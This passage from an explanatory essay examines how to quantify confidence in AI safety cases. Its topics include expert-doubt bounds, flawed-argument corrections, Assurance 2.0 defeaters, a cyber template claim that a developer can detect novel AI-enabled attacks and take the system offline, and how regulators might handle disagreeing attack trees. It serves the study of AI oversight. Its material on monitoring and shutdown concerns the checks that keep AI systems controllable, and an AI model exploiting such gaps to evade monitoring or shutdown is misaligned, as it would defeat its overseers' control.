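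P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001 has a doubt, x, of 0.01, so the claim supports a failure probability no lower than about 0.011. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim tenfold, to 0.0001, with the same confidence would lower the bound only to 0.0101. The expert would need to be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim to support a failure probability of 0.001. Supporting one in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed to be that confident.

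The formula also applies to the chance of an attack in a year. A developer who relies on tree A's total of 0.01 to meet the limit of 0.02 needs about 99% confidence in it, whereas tree A needed only 75% of the weight in the weighted mixture. The bound requires more because it assumes that an attack is certain if tree A is wrong, while the mixture assumes that tree B or C is then right and the risk is about 0.05.

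That assumption is often too pessimistic, since exceeding a limit rarely makes a disaster certain. If the expert could also show that the claim of 0.001 is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the bound would fall from 0.011 to about 0.002. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for such arguments but consider them harder to defend. Rival trees help support them by showing how high experts think the risk could be, but they don't set an upper limit.

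Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge a safety function of a critical system. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, but their answers implied an average of about 0.01, because a small chance of a high value can dominate an average. Reporting only the majority's answer would have hidden the views of a quarter of the panel. Assessors sometimes make an informal allowance for such doubts. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, doubts about how the protection software had been developed reduced the system's credited reliability by a factor of ten.

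### When the argument may be flawed

A missing pathway is one of several ways in which the argument behind a risk estimate can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate is really the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The corrected risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is about eleven times the original figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possible flaw. The worst-case bound uses the same calculation but assumes that harm is certain if the argument is seriously flawed.

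It is hard to estimate how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a large medical database that found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 per 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share of flawed papers is probably higher still. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. For example, hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of cases.

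Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in an argument's background theory, its model and its calculation. If each is 99% likely to be adequate, given that the earlier ones are, the argument has about a 3% chance of being flawed. The structure of a fault tree is part of the model. A small omission does not make the tree flawed in this sense, because a model only has to be accurate enough for its purpose.

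Structural disagreement gives more direct evidence about the chance of a flaw than retraction rates do. If two reviewers' trees contradict each other on a point that changes the result, at least one must be inadequate. A reader with no reason to prefer either should therefore assign each tree at least a 50% chance of being flawed. In the one-in-a-million example, that would raise the corrected risk to about one in 2,000.

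Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate of moderate risk as easily as raise it. For example, if tree A put the risk at 0.01 but had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 0.001 if it were, the estimate would fall slightly, to 0.0099. Ord and colleagues reply to this objection that they are concerned with extremely low estimates, where almost any alternative is higher. The correction therefore matters most for claims that a catastrophe is nearly impossible.

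### A missing pathway as a defeater

These formulas change the risk estimate but leave the flaw in the argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a method that requires the developer to deal with the flaw first. Before estimating probabilities, assessors check that every claim follows from the claims and evidence beneath it, and they search for defeaters.

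According to Barrett and colleagues, if a defeater has been neither confirmed nor refuted, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. If a developer submits a case that follows tree A and a reviewer proposes tree B's second route, the case fails for the time being, even if most experts prefer tree A. The developer can then show that the route does not work, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

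The second route can't count as negligible, because on tree B's figures its probability is 0.04 a year, twice the limit. A route with a one-in-a-million chance probably could count as negligible, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, warn that many small doubts can add up to a serious one. They suggest that ten minor warnings from a software checking tool might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

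The best reason to resolve a dispute about a pathway instead of averaging reviewers' judgments is that the pathway's existence is often a question of fact. If nine reviewers overlook a real pathway and the tenth finds it, averaging with equal weights gives it a tenth of the importance it should have. The reviewer who found it may know more about that kind of attack.

But some doubts cannot be settled before a decision is due. Barrett and colleagues found one in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. If its monitoring for novel attacks might miss some, the developer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which means estimating the likelihood and severity of attacks nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases. Someone must also decide which proposed pathways are credible enough to delay a release, and experts who draw different trees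 are likely to disagree about that too. Assurance 2.0 therefore still needs rough probabilities to separate serious defeaters from minor ones.

### Putting numbers on an AI cyber case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in one part of that template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on three steps: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days, and they then switch the system off within another day. Each step has its own evidence and a condition under which that evidence applies. A further condition links the three steps to the seven-day claim, so the argument has seven components.

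Barrett and colleagues multiplied illustrative probabilities for the components and got an overall confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, subtracting the doubt in every component from 1, gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% by either method, each component would need a confidence of about 99.3%, and these components were only a small part of the whole case. They think such confidence would be very hard to achieve for claims about people and organisations.

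Both methods give a more thorough case a lower score. If a developer adds three more components, each also at 99.3%, the product falls from 95% to 93%. A developer could therefore make the case look stronger by leaving out a difficult pathway. Treating completeness as a claim can correct this. For example, a developer might be 95% confident in the listed claims but only 70% confident that the list is complete, which gives 66.5% overall. Adding a missing pathway might lower confidence in the claims to 94% but raise confidence in completeness to 80%, which would bring the overall figure up to 75%.

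Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are too low and barely depend on the argument's structure. They still consider multiplication correct for the seven-day claim, where each step depends on the one before. For a case divided by hazard, they use a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the division is complete and has no overlaps gives 89.6%.

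This average is the chance that the system copes with whichever hazard arises. But every route has to be secure against an attacker who can search for the weakest one. If the three parts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68%. An average may therefore suit equipment failures but give too much confidence against an attacker who adapts.

### Results that make no sense

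Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA doubt that such calculations can support a decision to put a critical system into service. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they reviewed twelve techniques and for nine of them found examples with implausible results. For two others, they had no worked example to build on.

One of these examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss, is about a missing pathway. In it, a safety claim depends on engineers having eliminated two hazards and on the list of hazards being complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Someone using this technique could be almost certain that the list was incomplete and still conclude that the system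 was probably safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method doesn't have this fault. It multiplies confidence in the hazards by confidence in the list, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%. They would reject a case with 0.01% confidence in its list before doing any calculation. Similarly, for an example in which 19 strong claims hide one very weak one, they reply that an assessor would already have found the weak claim unsound. Rejecting weak claims first works when everyone agrees which claims are weak, but it helps less when half the reviewers think a route is closed and half think it is open.

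In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, the result depends on how an analyst divides the case. Two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and expect assessors to have less confidence in each of the smaller parts. But people in the car experiment did not adjust properly when a branch was split, which gives some reason to doubt that assessors would. It is safer to make the ten parts share the original claim's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

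Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that almost nobody has tested these techniques, and better formulas do not fix that. Only two of the twelve came with a study of users. In one, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same argument twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method also relies on worked examples. They recommend it mainly as an addition to logical review, for comparing arguments and finding weak points. The evidence supports this use better than it supports a rule of approving any system that scores above 95%.

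### Two arguments from the same pathway map

A developer can support a claim with more than one argument, for example that a model lacks the skill to carry out an attack and that filters would block the attempt. If either argument would be enough on its own and their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is the product of their individual probabilities of being wrong. Two arguments that each justify 90% confidence would together justify 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.

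A second argument adds less confidence if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby show that two arguments with 49% confidence each give 74% confidence together if they are independent, but anything from 49% to 98% if their relationship is unknown. Ord and colleagues expect a second argument to reduce doubt considerably only if it is independent of the first.

Arguments that start from the same map of pathways share any gap in it. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the map is complete and, if it is, 90% confident in each of two otherwise independent arguments. If neither argument covers missing pathways, together they support a confidence of 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. A third argument of the same quality would raise this to 89.9%, and no number of such arguments could take it past 90%.

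To justify more confidence, a developer needs evidence about its breakdown of harm pathways, or an argument that does not depend on that breakdown. A second team with a different background could produce its own breakdown before seeing the first. Strict limits on what a system can access may block pathways that nobody has listed, though the developer would still have to show that the limits hold.

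### Whether safety cases help

Some critics doubt the value of safety cases, whether or not they include numbers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that setting out to argue for a system's safety harms researchers' thinking. He would rather they collected evidence.

Safety cases in traditional industries can also become a paper exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted. Industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) favours them but acknowledges that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that they are effective as a way of regulating.

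Feakins and colleagues reply that the critics are describing a bad kind of safety case, which a developer writes after building the system to justify releasing it. In their view, a proper case begins during design, and engineers use it to collect evidence about risk throughout the system's life. This answers part of Greenblatt's objection, because the work would include the evidence-gathering he wants. It does not show that AI companies would write cases this way, and the lack of evidence applies to good safety cases as well as bad ones.

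Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased, so they propose assigning opponents to look for flaws. The first opponents would be members of the team, followed by colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A written case makes such reviews easier, as DeepMind's did, but only if the developer publishes it or shows it to reviewers who can draw up their own pathways.

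### What to do when the reviewers' trees differ

A regulator with trees A, B and C can first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If the limit were 0.1 instead of 0.02, all three totals would meet it, as would the 0.086 total for a tree combining the second route and the weakened defences. The regulator could then approve the system and record the disagreement. The record should include the assumptions behind the totals, because if an attempt became certain, the combined tree's total would rise to 0.17, above the limit.

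With a limit of 0.02, the disagreement does matter. The table shows how four changes to the system would affect the estimates. The last two columns assume equal weights.

| Change | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Pooled risk | Confidence that risk is below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.036 | One third |
| Block the second route | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.023 | Two thirds |
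| Remove the AI's help | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.013 | Two thirds |
| Halve the chance of an attempt, to 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.018 | One third |
| Cut the chance of an attempt to 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.014 | Certain, if one of the trees is right |

An attempt is the first step in every tree, so halving its probability halves all three totals, whichever expert is right. This would also reduce the risk from attack routes that nobody has listed, but not from accidents. The developer might make attempts less likely by checking users' identities, but would need evidence that attackers did not get access another way.

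Halving attempts brings the pooled risk under the limit but leaves confidence at one third, because trees B and C still exceed 0.02. Blocking the second route raises confidence to two thirds but leaves the pooled risk too high. A regulator therefore has to say in advance which standard applies. The pooled risk is the better guide to how much harm to expect, while a confidence requirement protects against approving a system that is too dangerous according to most of the credible trees. A cautious regulator could require both. If the confidence requirement were above two thirds, only the cut to 0.19 would meet both standards, out of these changes.

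Testing a disputed step is often cheaper than changing the system. Trees A and C differ only in how often the defences fail against an attacker with the AI's help, which is 10% of the time in tree A and 50% in tree C. Suppose testers with the AI's help make ten independent attempts and get through once. That result is about 40 times as likely if tree A's figure is correct than if tree C's is, so tree C loses nearly all its weight. The result doesn't count against tree B, which has the same figure as tree A for this step. The pooled risk therefore falls only to 0.030, and the system still fails. The regulator would also need a test of the second route.

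Barrett and colleagues advise developers to first investigate the defeaters that are most likely to be correct and easiest to check. The example suggests that developers should also ask whether any result could change the decision. If the regulator could afford only one of the two tests, and a favorable result from either would still leave the pooled risk above 0.02, the money might be better spent on reducing attempts.

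The developer can also narrow its claim to cover only attacks by the original route, stating that these are below the limit. This removes the dispute about tree B's second route but not the one about tree C. It makes the safety case more accurate without making anyone safer, so someone else must take responsibility for the excluded route. Narrowing the system's permitted use can reduce the risk as well as the claim, if the second route requires a feature that the developer agrees to switch off.

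If none of these measures is enough, the regulator should withhold approval or allow only a limited release. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional rating and raising it after a period of successful operation, provided that the risk during that period is acceptable. A year without an attack would rule out the worst case in their bound, in which an attack was certain. But it would hardly help the regulator choose between trees A, B and C, because even with an annual risk of 0.05, most years would pass without an attack. If the trees started with equal weights, the pooled risk would fall below 0.02 only after 44 years without an attack. A limited release can therefore reveal gross errors, but it cannot settle a disagreement of this size.
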